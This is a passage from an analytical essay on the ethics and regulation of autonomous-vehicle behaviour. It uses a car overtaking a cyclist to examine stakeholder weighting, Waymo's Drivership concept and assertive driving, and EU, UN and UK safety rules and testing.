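$F_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s average score over the whole trajectory, and $w_i$ is their weight. Unlike an SVO angle, this formula can treat a cyclist and an oncoming driver separately. The balance function $B$ is 1 when all weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is 0. Suryana and colleagues added it to stop designers from ignoring any stakeholder.

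The balance function $B$ gives the cyclist little protection. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and can't change their order. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 1%, the car would choose the same trajectory with or without $B$. The function affects the choice only when a weight is zero, because every trajectory then scores zero and the method can't rank them.

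Averaging over time is probably also part of why the small-gap pass ranked first at equal weights. If a close pass lowers the cyclist's score to 0.25 for two seconds of a 20-second plan and leaves it at 1 otherwise, her average is still about 0.93. A passenger stuck behind her is unhappy for much longer. Scoring each stakeholder by their worst moment, as the Munich planner does for risk, would make the close pass look considerably worse.

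The method is more promising for examining a car's choices. An investigator can work out which weights would have made a car's chosen trajectory the best option. If a close pass is the best option only when the cyclist is given very little weight, the company should explain that choice, even if its network contains no explicit weights. Many different weights may fit a single choice, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but a large set of choices would narrow the range.

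### Eighteen experts and one cyclist

Both methods take the stakeholders' reasons as given. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues looked for those reasons in the expert interviews mentioned in the first section. They contacted 35 specialists and interviewed 18, 12 from academia and six from industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel.

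The experts' reasons fell into 13 categories, including legal compliance, fairness, passenger comfort, local customs and emissions. A single manoeuvre often involved several. One expert thought AVs should adapt to local yielding customs, while another wanted them to follow the law at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore it.

The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The passenger had an important meeting, the cyclist was riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane was empty, but no safe passing zone was in sight. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why, but not what the car should do. Some experts volunteered an opinion on that, and at least six said it should overtake. The only one who said it should stay behind was also the only specialist in the legal aspects of AVs. It is unknown what the other experts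 would have recommended.

The same reason sometimes led to opposite conclusions. One expert cited safety for staying behind the cyclist, since overtaking is risky, and another cited it for overtaking, since a slow car disrupts the traffic behind. The law also varies by country. A British expert pointed out that UK drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph on such a road, which removes one of the conflicts there. A list of reasons therefore helps developers avoid overlooking something, but they can't determine from it which manoeuvre the reasons support.

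Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from the interviews:

- The AV must always put safety first.
- Where strict legal compliance gets in the way of values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the AV should act pragmatically, provided safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law remains the default, but limited departures may be justified when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

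This is more permissive than D'Amato and colleagues' principles, under which comfort and delay never justify breaking an explicit rule. The condition that safety be "fully maintained" is also hard to apply, because overtaking almost always changes somebody's risk. A strict reading would forbid nearly every pass. Any looser reading requires a limit on acceptable risk, which the guidelines don't provide.

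The interviewers also asked the experts to rank the passenger, cyclist and policymaker by importance, but left those answers for a later study. That ranking would come from people who study or build AVs, and the researchers didn't choose any of them to speak for cyclists.

### What people expect and what they approve of

Waymo has approached the same problem through road users' expectations. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, most of whom work at the company, propose a concept of good driving called Drivership. It starts from a distinction by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri between two kinds of expectation, and adds a third:

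- An empirical expectation is a belief about what people will do.
- A normative expectation is a belief about what they ought to do.
- A furtherance expectation is a belief about what they could do to improve traffic, even if nobody yet regards it as a duty.

After a minor collision on a freeway, a driver may expect the other car to flee but think that both cars ought to pull onto the shoulder. Researchers and police may know that it would be safer still for both to take the next exit and stop there. What people think drivers ought to do can also be what would make the roads safer. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* gives the example of sobriety, which people think drivers owe each other, although everyone expects some drivers to be drunk.

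Fraade-Blanar and colleagues base good driving on normative expectations that society shares and that a vehicle can physically meet. For instance, nobody can fairly expect a car to stop from 60 mph in 75 feet when the average is about 132. Their concept covers both safety and courtesy, but only safety is required for driving to count as good.

These terms identify what imitation learning lacks. Recordings of human driving are evidence for empirical expectations but not for normative ones, so a policy cloned from drivers who speed can do what people expect without doing what they approve of. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues reject a benchmark based on how often humans break rules as too weak. They also reject a demand for perfect compliance, because a car may have to break a rule in an emergency or when a police officer directs it to. (The driver reference models in the next section differ in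 the same way, since some represent typical drivers and others represent attentive, sober ones.)

Drivership is less helpful when normative expectations conflict or don't exist. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that society hasn't settled some matters, such as whether drivers should talk on a hands-free phone. They hope that assessing Drivership will expose conflicts between stakeholders and help resolve them, but they give no method for choosing between the expectations of a cyclist who wants a wide gap and a driver who wants everyone to respect the centre line. They leave that choice to future consensus among developers, policymakers and the public.

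The paper's definition of a shared norm also doesn't fit its appeal to Scanlon's test of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, because it counts only strong, stable norms that most of the population follows. Most drivers might agree that cyclists should keep to the gutter, but a cyclist could still reasonably reject that. Under this definition, the speed limit may not count as a norm on highways where most drivers exceed it, although the paper uses speeding as an example of people falling short of what others think they ought to do.

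Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want to use Drivership in judging whether an AV's risks are reasonable. They say a risk can be reasonable even if a severe collision results, as long as the AV drove properly. Whoever chooses the norms for proper driving therefore influences which crashes count against the AV. They list many possible sources for these norms, from traffic rules and driver training to interviews and casual conversations, so a developer has a good deal of freedom in choosing them.

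### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

At about the same time, Waymo was testing more humanlike driving in San Francisco so that passengers would arrive sooner, SFist (2025) reported in June. David Margines, a director of product management there, said assertive drivers are more predictable because they "do things that you expect other humans on the road to do". According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, Margines had thought there might be a trade-off between following every law and getting people to their destinations in reasonable time, but said there wasn't.

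By December, Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, was telling Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A person would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

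Several people who spoke to Bindley had mixed or unfavourable impressions of Waymo's driving. Sophia Yen saw two Waymos change lanes in a zigzag through a tunnel and compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. Another Waymo surprised Marc Schreiber on a crosswalk by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, was happier because the cars now handled downtown traffic well enough for her to use them there, but she had sometimes felt that a car went very close to another vehicle.

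These are anecdotes, and Ludwick wouldn't comment on particular incidents. An outsider can't tell whether the U-turn in San Bruno came from the new settings or from a mistake. In the NPR interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said the company had been clear that it wasn't deliberately making the cars bend rules.

Ludwick's argument about passive cars has some support. A car that always gives way invites others to take advantage of it, as the game-theoretic models predict, and a car that stops can endanger or delay people behind it. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader described Waymos freezing at minor obstacles and causing jams. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* discusses a power outage during which the cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. But assertiveness wouldn't necessarily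 have prevented those jams. A car that doesn't know what to do at a dark traffic light needs better judgement or faster help, and pushing ahead could make things worse.

Drivership's distinction helps separate good changes from bad. People expect a driver to go round the truck, and most of them probably approve if the other lane is clear. Human drivers also commonly accelerate behind a pedestrian's back, but Schreiber objected to this. Margines appeals only to what people expect other drivers to do, whereas his colleagues' paper says good driving depends on what people think drivers ought to do. Predictability makes traffic safer, because many conflicts start when one road user surprises another, but it doesn't justify every habit that people have learned to predict.

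People may also hold software to a different standard from themselves. Cossette Drossler told Bindley that she makes rolling stops when she thinks it is safe and doesn't want to wait behind a Waymo that stops completely in an empty neighbourhood. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk. A friend had told her of a Waymo that rolled through a junction, though the company says it designs its cars to stop fully. A survey with only one question would not show that her expectations of AVs conflict.

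Crash statistics can't settle the matter either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports Waymo's estimate that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. This is strong evidence that the cars are safe overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the assertive settings or include pedestrians who were frightened but unhurt. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

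Ludwick's reasons concern traffic flow and the company's growth. A company that followed value-sensitive design would also ask pedestrians how soon a car may move off behind them, before sending the new behaviour to the whole fleet.

### Ethical goal functions

An ethical goal function, which the previous section described as an explicit layer in a car's software, could take that choice away from the company. It would express mathematically what society expects from a vehicle, and developers would have to follow it as they now follow a technical standard. A simple version resembles an ordinary planner's cost function, with weights for things like injury, delay and breaches of traffic law, but the weights would reflect society's expectations rather than the company's choices.

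Leon Kester, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO who helped develop the idea, says in European Scientist that legislators should enact the function once people have agreed on it. Cars would then optimise within set boundaries, so nobody would have to write a rule for every situation. Kester also wants a feedback loop through which society can change the function if the results no longer match its goals.

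Researchers have tried two ways of finding out what to put in it. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) used a choice experiment, which infers weights from the options people choose, as does the voting system built on the Moral Machine. Suppose that, on an empty road, people are evenly split between a car that waits 60 seconds behind a cyclist and one that crosses the line at once. If the options are otherwise alike, crossing the line has the same weight as a minute's delay. The method gives a planner the relative weights it needs, but only for the population and situations studied. Gros and colleagues note that their participants were Dutch and judged written descriptions, not moving traffic.

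For *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus service. Of the eight kinds of value they asked about, safety, legality and trust mattered most and cost mattered least. Participants broadly agreed on several "red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, protect all road users equally, and not take risks to save time or money.

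Some of these would be hard to program. A bus that never took any risk to save time could hardly ever overtake a cyclist. Participants presumably meant that it should take no unreasonable risks, so someone still has to decide how much risk is reasonable. A planner also can't calculate trust for a single trajectory, because trust depends on what people learn about the service over months.

The two groups also seemed to disagree about breaking rules. Workshop participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey them. Survey respondents who had to choose between an injury and a broken rule wanted the vehicle to minimise harm. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the situations differently, and propose showing participants simulated traffic and asking which behaviour they would accept. That would be a clear improvement, because someone who endorses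 "always obey the rules" in a discussion may change their mind after seeing a bus squeeze past a cyclist rather than cross into an empty lane.

Another advantage of workshops over surveys is that participants can hear objections and revise their views before anyone turns them into weights. A cyclist can explain why a gap of 70 centimetres is frightening, and a bus passenger can explain what a ten-minute delay means for someone with a hospital appointment. Two workshops can't represent a country, but a regulator could repeat the exercise with randomly selected groups, reserving enough places for people who walk and cycle.

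### Who counts, and for how much

Every method in this section depends on a list of stakeholders, and a small change to the list can change the result. In this invented example, a designer gives each group equal weight.

| Option | Policymaker | Passenger | Cyclist | Average of three | Drivers queuing behind | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
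| Wide pass | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

With three groups, the car passes wide. It passes close once the designer adds the drivers queuing behind, who want the same thing as the passenger. These drivers have a legitimate interest, and the cyclist's weight relative to each of the other groups is unchanged, but two groups now favour speed and only one represents the cyclist's safety. A company that wanted faster cars could get them by adding groups that favour speed.

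Designers could avoid this by weighting interests instead of groups, or by choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. The second approach selects the wide pass no matter how many impatient drivers are on the list. But like other maximin rules, it could let one stakeholder with an exaggerated score override everyone else.

The Delft group's list of stakeholders also omits oncoming drivers, though it includes a policymaker. On a blind bend, the policymaker's small penalty for crossing the line therefore has to represent the risk to an oncoming driver's life. A better list would start with everyone who could be hurt or delayed and treat the law as a separate constraint, or as evidence of what those people have agreed to.

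Developers know most about what their cars can do, but they also gain from faster trips. Experts notice considerations that the public may miss, and surveys reach people whom neither developers nor experts would think to invite. Public deliberation followed by legislation seems the best way to set the main weights, provided that developers publish how they translate them into software. Legislators can't specify how quickly a car may move off behind every pedestrian, so companies will keep some discretion and should at least have to state how they used it.

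These frameworks are most useful for identifying which human conduct is worth copying, because Drivership separates habits that people merely expect from those they endorse. They also help a company justify a choice, since it can name the reason that led the car to act and, if it meets the tracing condition, the people who approved the setting. They make it easier to see how different people are weighed against one another, but don't settle how they should be. In rare situations, stakeholders may have no expectations, and a supervisor can respond only to reasons that someone has already turned into a score.

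## Legal standards, authority and testing

Since 2017, official commissions have published ethical guidance for AVs, and governments have started to turn parts of it into rules that a vehicle must meet before it can drive itself on public roads. Some of these rules set a safety level, which limits how much harm AVs may cause overall. Others set values, which determine how a car weighs one person's interests against another's. A fleet can meet a safety level and still give too little weight to cyclists' interests.

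### What three ethics codes require

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission, which published 20 rules in 2017. The commission accepts AVs only if they cause less harm than human drivers. When a crash is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Under rule 9, it may not distinguish between people by features such as age, gender or physical constitution. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) points out that this rule conflicts with the preferences the Moral Machine recorded. The commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and says that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

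Engineers can code the ban on personal features by leaving those features out of the harm formula, as the Munich team did with age and gender. The ban on offsetting is much harder to code because, under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In the crash with four pedestrians and one passenger, a car that minimises expected deaths swerves into the wall. That looks like offsetting one life against four, but a general program for reducing casualties would do the same. The commission thought that nobody could fully standardise such dilemmas, and its rules don't resolve this one.

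The European Commission's expert group, which reported in 2020, focused more on what happens before a crash. It thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable collision. It said this behaviour can still be ethical if it results from how the car distributes risk all the time, and if this improves both safety and equality between types of road user. The group also said that no type of road user should face more danger from AVs than from conventional driving. The Munich risk planner is one attempt to put this advice into code. To check whether a car increases the danger to any type of road user, a regulator would need crash records for each type, because a single manoeuvre can't show this.

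In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 39003, which gives guiding principles for driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call the principles laudable but of little practical use. Under the ones they quote, a vehicle should change lanes only into an empty slot and without dangerous consequences, always be prepared for other vehicles to appear suddenly, and show "respect and kindness" to other road users.

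That verdict is a bit harsh on the principle about sudden appearances, because engineers could express it as a limit on speed $v$:

$$v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le d$$

Here $\rho$ is the car's response time, $b$ is its braking rate and $d$ is how far ahead it can see. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that can see only 10 metres ahead would have to stay below about 30 km/h to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle just beyond its view. At that speed, it could not stop for a child who steps out from behind a van three metres away. Someone has to decide how suddenly an obstacle can appear and still be one the car should be ready for.

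| Demand | Source | How engineers could code it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people before property and animals | German commission | As a ranked rule |
| Ignore age and gender in an unavoidable crash | German commission | By leaving both out of the harm formula |
| Don't offset victims against one another | German commission | Unclear, since reducing the number of injuries may be allowed |
| Expose no type of road user to more danger than now | EU expert group | Only partly, because a regulator has to check it on fleet data |
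| Be ready for sudden appearances | ISO 39003 | As a speed limit, once someone defines "sudden" |
| Show kindness | ISO 39003 | No agreed measure exists |

### Values in EU law

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles makes some of these values binding. It requires a car to give the protection of human life the highest priority. When a risk to somebody's life is unavoidable, the software may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not put the lives of people inside the car above the lives of those outside, and it should take road users' vulnerability into account.

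These provisions exclude several of the methods described earlier. A planner that minimises only the AV's own risk would be unlawful. Any setting of the ethical knob above 0.5 would probably be unlawful too, because it counts the passenger's life for more than a pedestrian's. The regulation doesn't forbid a car from giving its passenger less weight than a pedestrian. It is unclear whether a car that always brakes in its lane complies, because its software doesn't rank people, but braking can still protect the passenger while leaving people in the road at greater risk.

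The provisions on vulnerability and personal characteristics could conflict too. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a car that estimated age to predict injuries would be both responding to vulnerability and weighting people by a personal characteristic. The easiest reading is that a car may treat a cyclist differently from a driver, but may not treat an old cyclist differently from a young one when a threat to life is unavoidable. The ban on using personal characteristics doesn't cover ordinary driving, so a car can slow down more for a child on the pavement.

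The regulation leaves most choices in everyday traffic to the manufacturer. It specifies that an automated bus's combined acceleration should normally stay below 2.4 m/s² for the comfort of standing passengers, but requires only "appropriate distances" from cyclists. The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account crash data and the performance of competent, careful drivers.

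The rules on recording data have a similar gap. A car must log when it deliberately crosses a lane line, but must keep that entry only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. If a car frightens a cyclist by passing too closely and nothing else happens, these rules don't require a record. All these provisions date from 2022, and the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March.

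### The UN regulation and Britain's draft principles

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law, while UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

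Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, consistent with the month given in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a first workshop on the subject in October.

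Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring once vehicles are on the road. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The rules mainly set a level of safety and a way to prove it, and don't determine how a car should divide the remaining risk between its passenger and a cyclist.

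Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

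The draft also sets the safety level at that of careful and competent human drivers, but it includes more values than the UN standard. Under principle 6, AVs should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, they should take particular care around people more at risk, such as cyclists and children. Elsewhere in the consultation, the department says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. That is stricter than principle 6, which seems to allow a small increase in cyclists' risk that isn't "disproportionate".

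Principle 1, that AVs should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, is more useful in the case of the cyclist on the narrow road. The Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and British law allows them to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at up to 10 mph. Together, these rules favour the wide pass when the cyclist is riding at 5 km/h (about 3 mph), so engineers don't have to choose a weight. If the cyclist were riding at 12 mph on the same road, the car would have to follow until the solid line ended or there was room to pass without crossing it.

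### Who the careful and competent driver is

Britain already holds human drivers to this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. Courts usually apply it after the event to one driver's conduct in one place, whereas a regulator approving an AV has to apply it in advance to software that will drive on thousands of roads.

The Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed British law on AVs, considered three possible standards:

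- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver

All respondents agreed that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. The average across human drivers includes those who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a competent and careful driver is better than average. Participants in six public workshops accepted the standard more readily once they understood this.

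The workshop participants described such a driver by behaviours like anticipating hazards, and seldom by crash rates. The Department for Transport followed them and based its principles on behaviours an examiner could check. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane keeping, that of a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be at least as safe as such drivers. This is plausible for familiar faults like tailgating but less certain for mistakes that hardly any human would make, and the department itself warns that AVs may introduce different risks.

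For emergencies, engineers use driver reference models, which are formulas that represent a human driver. Engineers replay a conflict, such as a car cutting in, with the model controlling the vehicle instead of the AV. The AV should avoid any crash that the model avoids, and a crash that the model can't avoid counts as unavoidable by that model's standard.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the model reacts. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². A model that starts braking after 1.0 seconds stops about two metres short, while one that starts after 1.4 seconds hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h. An AV that hit it at 20 km/h would fail against the quicker model but pass against the slower one.

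Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe three models of this kind. The Careful and Competent Driver Model comes from Japan's car makers and represents a good driver's attempts to avoid a collision in selected conflicts. The Fuzzy Safety Model represents a driver who anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk. NIEON represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes the first two models.

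In 2024, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared the two models in the UN regulation with real people's driving in SHRP2, a large collection of recordings from everyday traffic. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, both models departed significantly from the human drivers. The Careful and Competent Driver Model generally reacted later than people did, and the Fuzzy Safety Model reacted earlier. (Most of the researchers reporting this result work at Waymo, which developed NIEON.)

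The late reactions are the more serious problem. If a model that supposedly represents a careful driver reacts more slowly than the drivers in ordinary recordings, regulators could excuse an AV for crashes that those drivers would have avoided. Reacting early isn't necessarily a fault, since a careful driver presumably brakes sooner than most. But even a model that matched careful drivers perfectly in an emergency wouldn't help decide how much room to leave a cyclist when no collision is imminent.

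### Testing common sense

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2021) propose that tests of whether an AV follows the rules of the road should also test its common sense directly, because nobody should assume that it has the common sense of a human driver.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues start from trolley-style dilemmas, which are meant to reveal how a car makes choices. They keep that aim but substantially change the premises to make the tests useful to engineers and regulators. They summarise the qualities they look for as SPRUCE: safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

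A cyclist who has stopped to mend a chain would make a good test case. A tester could run the scenario many times, changing one fact at a time. The car should respond to whether the cyclist is getting back on and whether the crest of a hill hides oncoming traffic, but not to the colour of the cyclist's jacket. Nobody has to die in the scenario, and the car has more than two options, since it can wait, creep forward, pass or ask a remote operator for help.

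Such tests might have exposed the weakness behind the freeway incidents in California, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. Both the EU regulation and the British draft require a car to respond properly to roadworks and to instructions from police officers. Unlike a written requirement, a varied set of tests gives some evidence of whether the software will recognise an unusual arrangement of cones.

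Someone still has to grade the tests, and waiting a full minute behind the cyclist may seem reasonable to one examiner and obstructive to another. The six qualities can also conflict, for example when the safest response is to brake uncomfortably hard. Companies could train their software on a published list of scenarios, so regulators would need to keep some of them secret and change them often. Explainability is the quality most useful to someone the car has harmed, but the Department for Transport left it out of the draft principles because it thinks other parts of the framework can deal with it better.

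### What crash records can and can't prove

Once a fleet has driven far enough, regulators can examine its record on the road. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. This is strong evidence that the cars have prevented many injuries, but the total doesn't show who bears the remaining risk.

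| People injured | Human drivers | AV fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 80 | 4 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 2 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

The fleet injures 82% fewer people, but 20% more cyclists. Anyone who saw only the total would miss this.

Waymo's earlier results don't show such a shift. The Department for Transport cites an analysis of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, in which injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians and by 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. On these figures, all three groups are much safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers, which meets the EU expert group's condition for them. But if pedestrians and cyclists started with the same number of injury crashes, these reductions would leave cyclists with more than twice as many as pedestrians. Whether that is fair depends on how much safer the company could make its cars around cyclists,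 and how much that would increase the risk to others.

Even 270 million miles is a short distance for measuring deaths. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. A fleet with that death rate would record one death or none about one time in six. Deaths among a smaller group, such as cyclists, would take far longer to measure.

The comparison is also with actual drivers, including drunk ones, while the legal standard is a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the comparison group, Waymo's cars have 64% fewer than careful drivers. If careful drivers have 80% fewer than the comparison group, Waymo's cars have only 10% fewer than careful drivers. The fleet record alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

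The Department for Transport had similar reasons for leaving a numerical target out of its draft. For some time, British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Crash figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to let a new vehicle onto the road.

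Crash records leave out some of what matters. The incidents on Route 101 would add nothing to Waymo's injury count, although road workers were in the closed zone, and neither would a close pass that frightens a cyclist. Because companies keep updating their software, a total built up over several years also partly describes cars that no longer drive the same way.

### Reasonable disagreement and legitimate authority

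Even if the records were complete, people could still disagree about how much danger is acceptable to save time. Himmelreich's *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (2020) illustrates this with left turns across oncoming traffic. A car can make the turn or avoid the danger by taking a slower route around the block.

The small risk of each turn adds up across a fleet. If a left turn saves a minute compared with driving round the block but adds a one-in-ten-million chance of an injury, a fleet that makes a million such turns a day injures one extra person every ten days on average. Over those ten days, it saves its passengers about 167,000 hours. Driving round the block may also take the car over more crosswalks, which would move some of the risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians.

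Himmelreich argues that moral theory can't settle such a trade-off by itself. It is an open question whether one moral theory is correct, and even if one were, people should have some freedom to act on their own judgment and make mistakes.

Data on people's preferences are not enough to decide how an autonomous vehicle should behave. Surveys can measure disagreement but offer little help in resolving it. Drivers' willingness to yield at a crosswalk may also vary with the pedestrian's race, age and gender. Nobody should build that into a car, which is another reason not to copy human driving uncritically.

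He therefore treats the choice as a political one. People often disagree for good reasons, because they have different experiences and values. A society still needs one set of traffic rules, so it needs a way of deciding that people can accept even when they lose. It also matters who decides, because everyone might agree that a practice is wrong and still deny that a private company has the authority to regulate it.

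Using a procedure to settle these questions only moves the disagreement, since people also disagree about procedures. A fair vote could produce an unfair rule, such as one that gives cyclists' safety very little weight because few voters cycle. Procedures therefore need limits, such as the EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. But countries already have legislatures, regulators and courts that most people accept for similar decisions, such as setting speed limits. A cyclist who loses a public argument about passing distances can campaign to change the rule, which she couldn't do if the distance were a confidential setting in a company's software.

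Himmelreich's suggestion to let passengers set some of the driving parameters is weaker. He thinks this would show more respect for their values. It works for choices that mostly affect the passenger, such as how gently the car accelerates, but not for how much space it leaves a cyclist, for the same reason the ethical knob fails.

*Acceptable Misalignment*, a 2026 paper by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues on autonomous robots in general, argues that some conflict between what a robot does and what people want is inevitable, because not everyone can take part in choosing the robot's values and values change. The researchers propose that society can accept the remaining risk if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it. They focus mainly on robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Revision is easier with AVs, because a company can update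 a whole fleet when a public body revises its assessment.

### Public rules and developers' discretion

Developers have good arguments for discretion. They know their cars best, and they can fix a fault in days, while a new law would take years. Detailed rules can also become obsolete or delay cars that would save lives. Industry respondents told the British government that nobody had defined a standard higher than careful and competent driving, and that such a standard would not match the international rules.

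Discretion is riskier where a company's interests differ from those of the people around its cars. Martinho and colleagues examined 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test AVs in California. The reports covered many ethical issues, above all safety and cybersecurity, but didn't directly address dilemmas like the trolley problem. The companies seemed to favour designs that minimised their legal liability. The reports date from 2020 or earlier and were written for investors, customers and regulators, so they may not reveal how engineers made decisions.

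Minimising liability often protects people, because injuries lead to lawsuits. But it gives a company much less reason to care about a frightened cyclist who has no injury to sue over, or a pedestrian who waits longer at the kerb.

California's rules, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, limit discretion without specifying every manoeuvre. A manufacturer must certify that its cars follow the vehicle code, except when breaking it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. A car could cross the centre line if that were the only safe way round a cyclist, but not merely to save its passenger time. So it would have to wait behind a cyclist who has stopped to mend a chain, unless another provision let it pass. Legislators should settle such cases openly rather than leave companies to decide them in private.

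Cities also have a claim to take part, since they know their own streets. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in the city, including road danger, congestion and accessibility. A city that wants more people to walk might reasonably accept slower robotaxis than one that relies on cars.

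Legislators should set the main weights. They should also set firm limits, such as a minimum gap to cyclists and the highest risk a car may impose on anyone, and let developers choose how to meet those limits. Regulators should test for common sense and publish crash rates for each type of road user.

Existing rules answer only some of the ethical questions about autonomous vehicles. Under the British draft, data on human driving for cars to copy should come from people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the traffic rules. EU law stops companies from putting passengers first in a crash, but neither it nor the British draft specifies how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger five minutes. Cars must respond safely in rare situations, but regulators can check this only in the situations they think to test. Public rules are most useful for justifying a company's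 choices, because the company can cite a standard it didn't write for its own benefit. That justification is weaker when the standard requires "appropriate distances" and the company decides what is appropriate.
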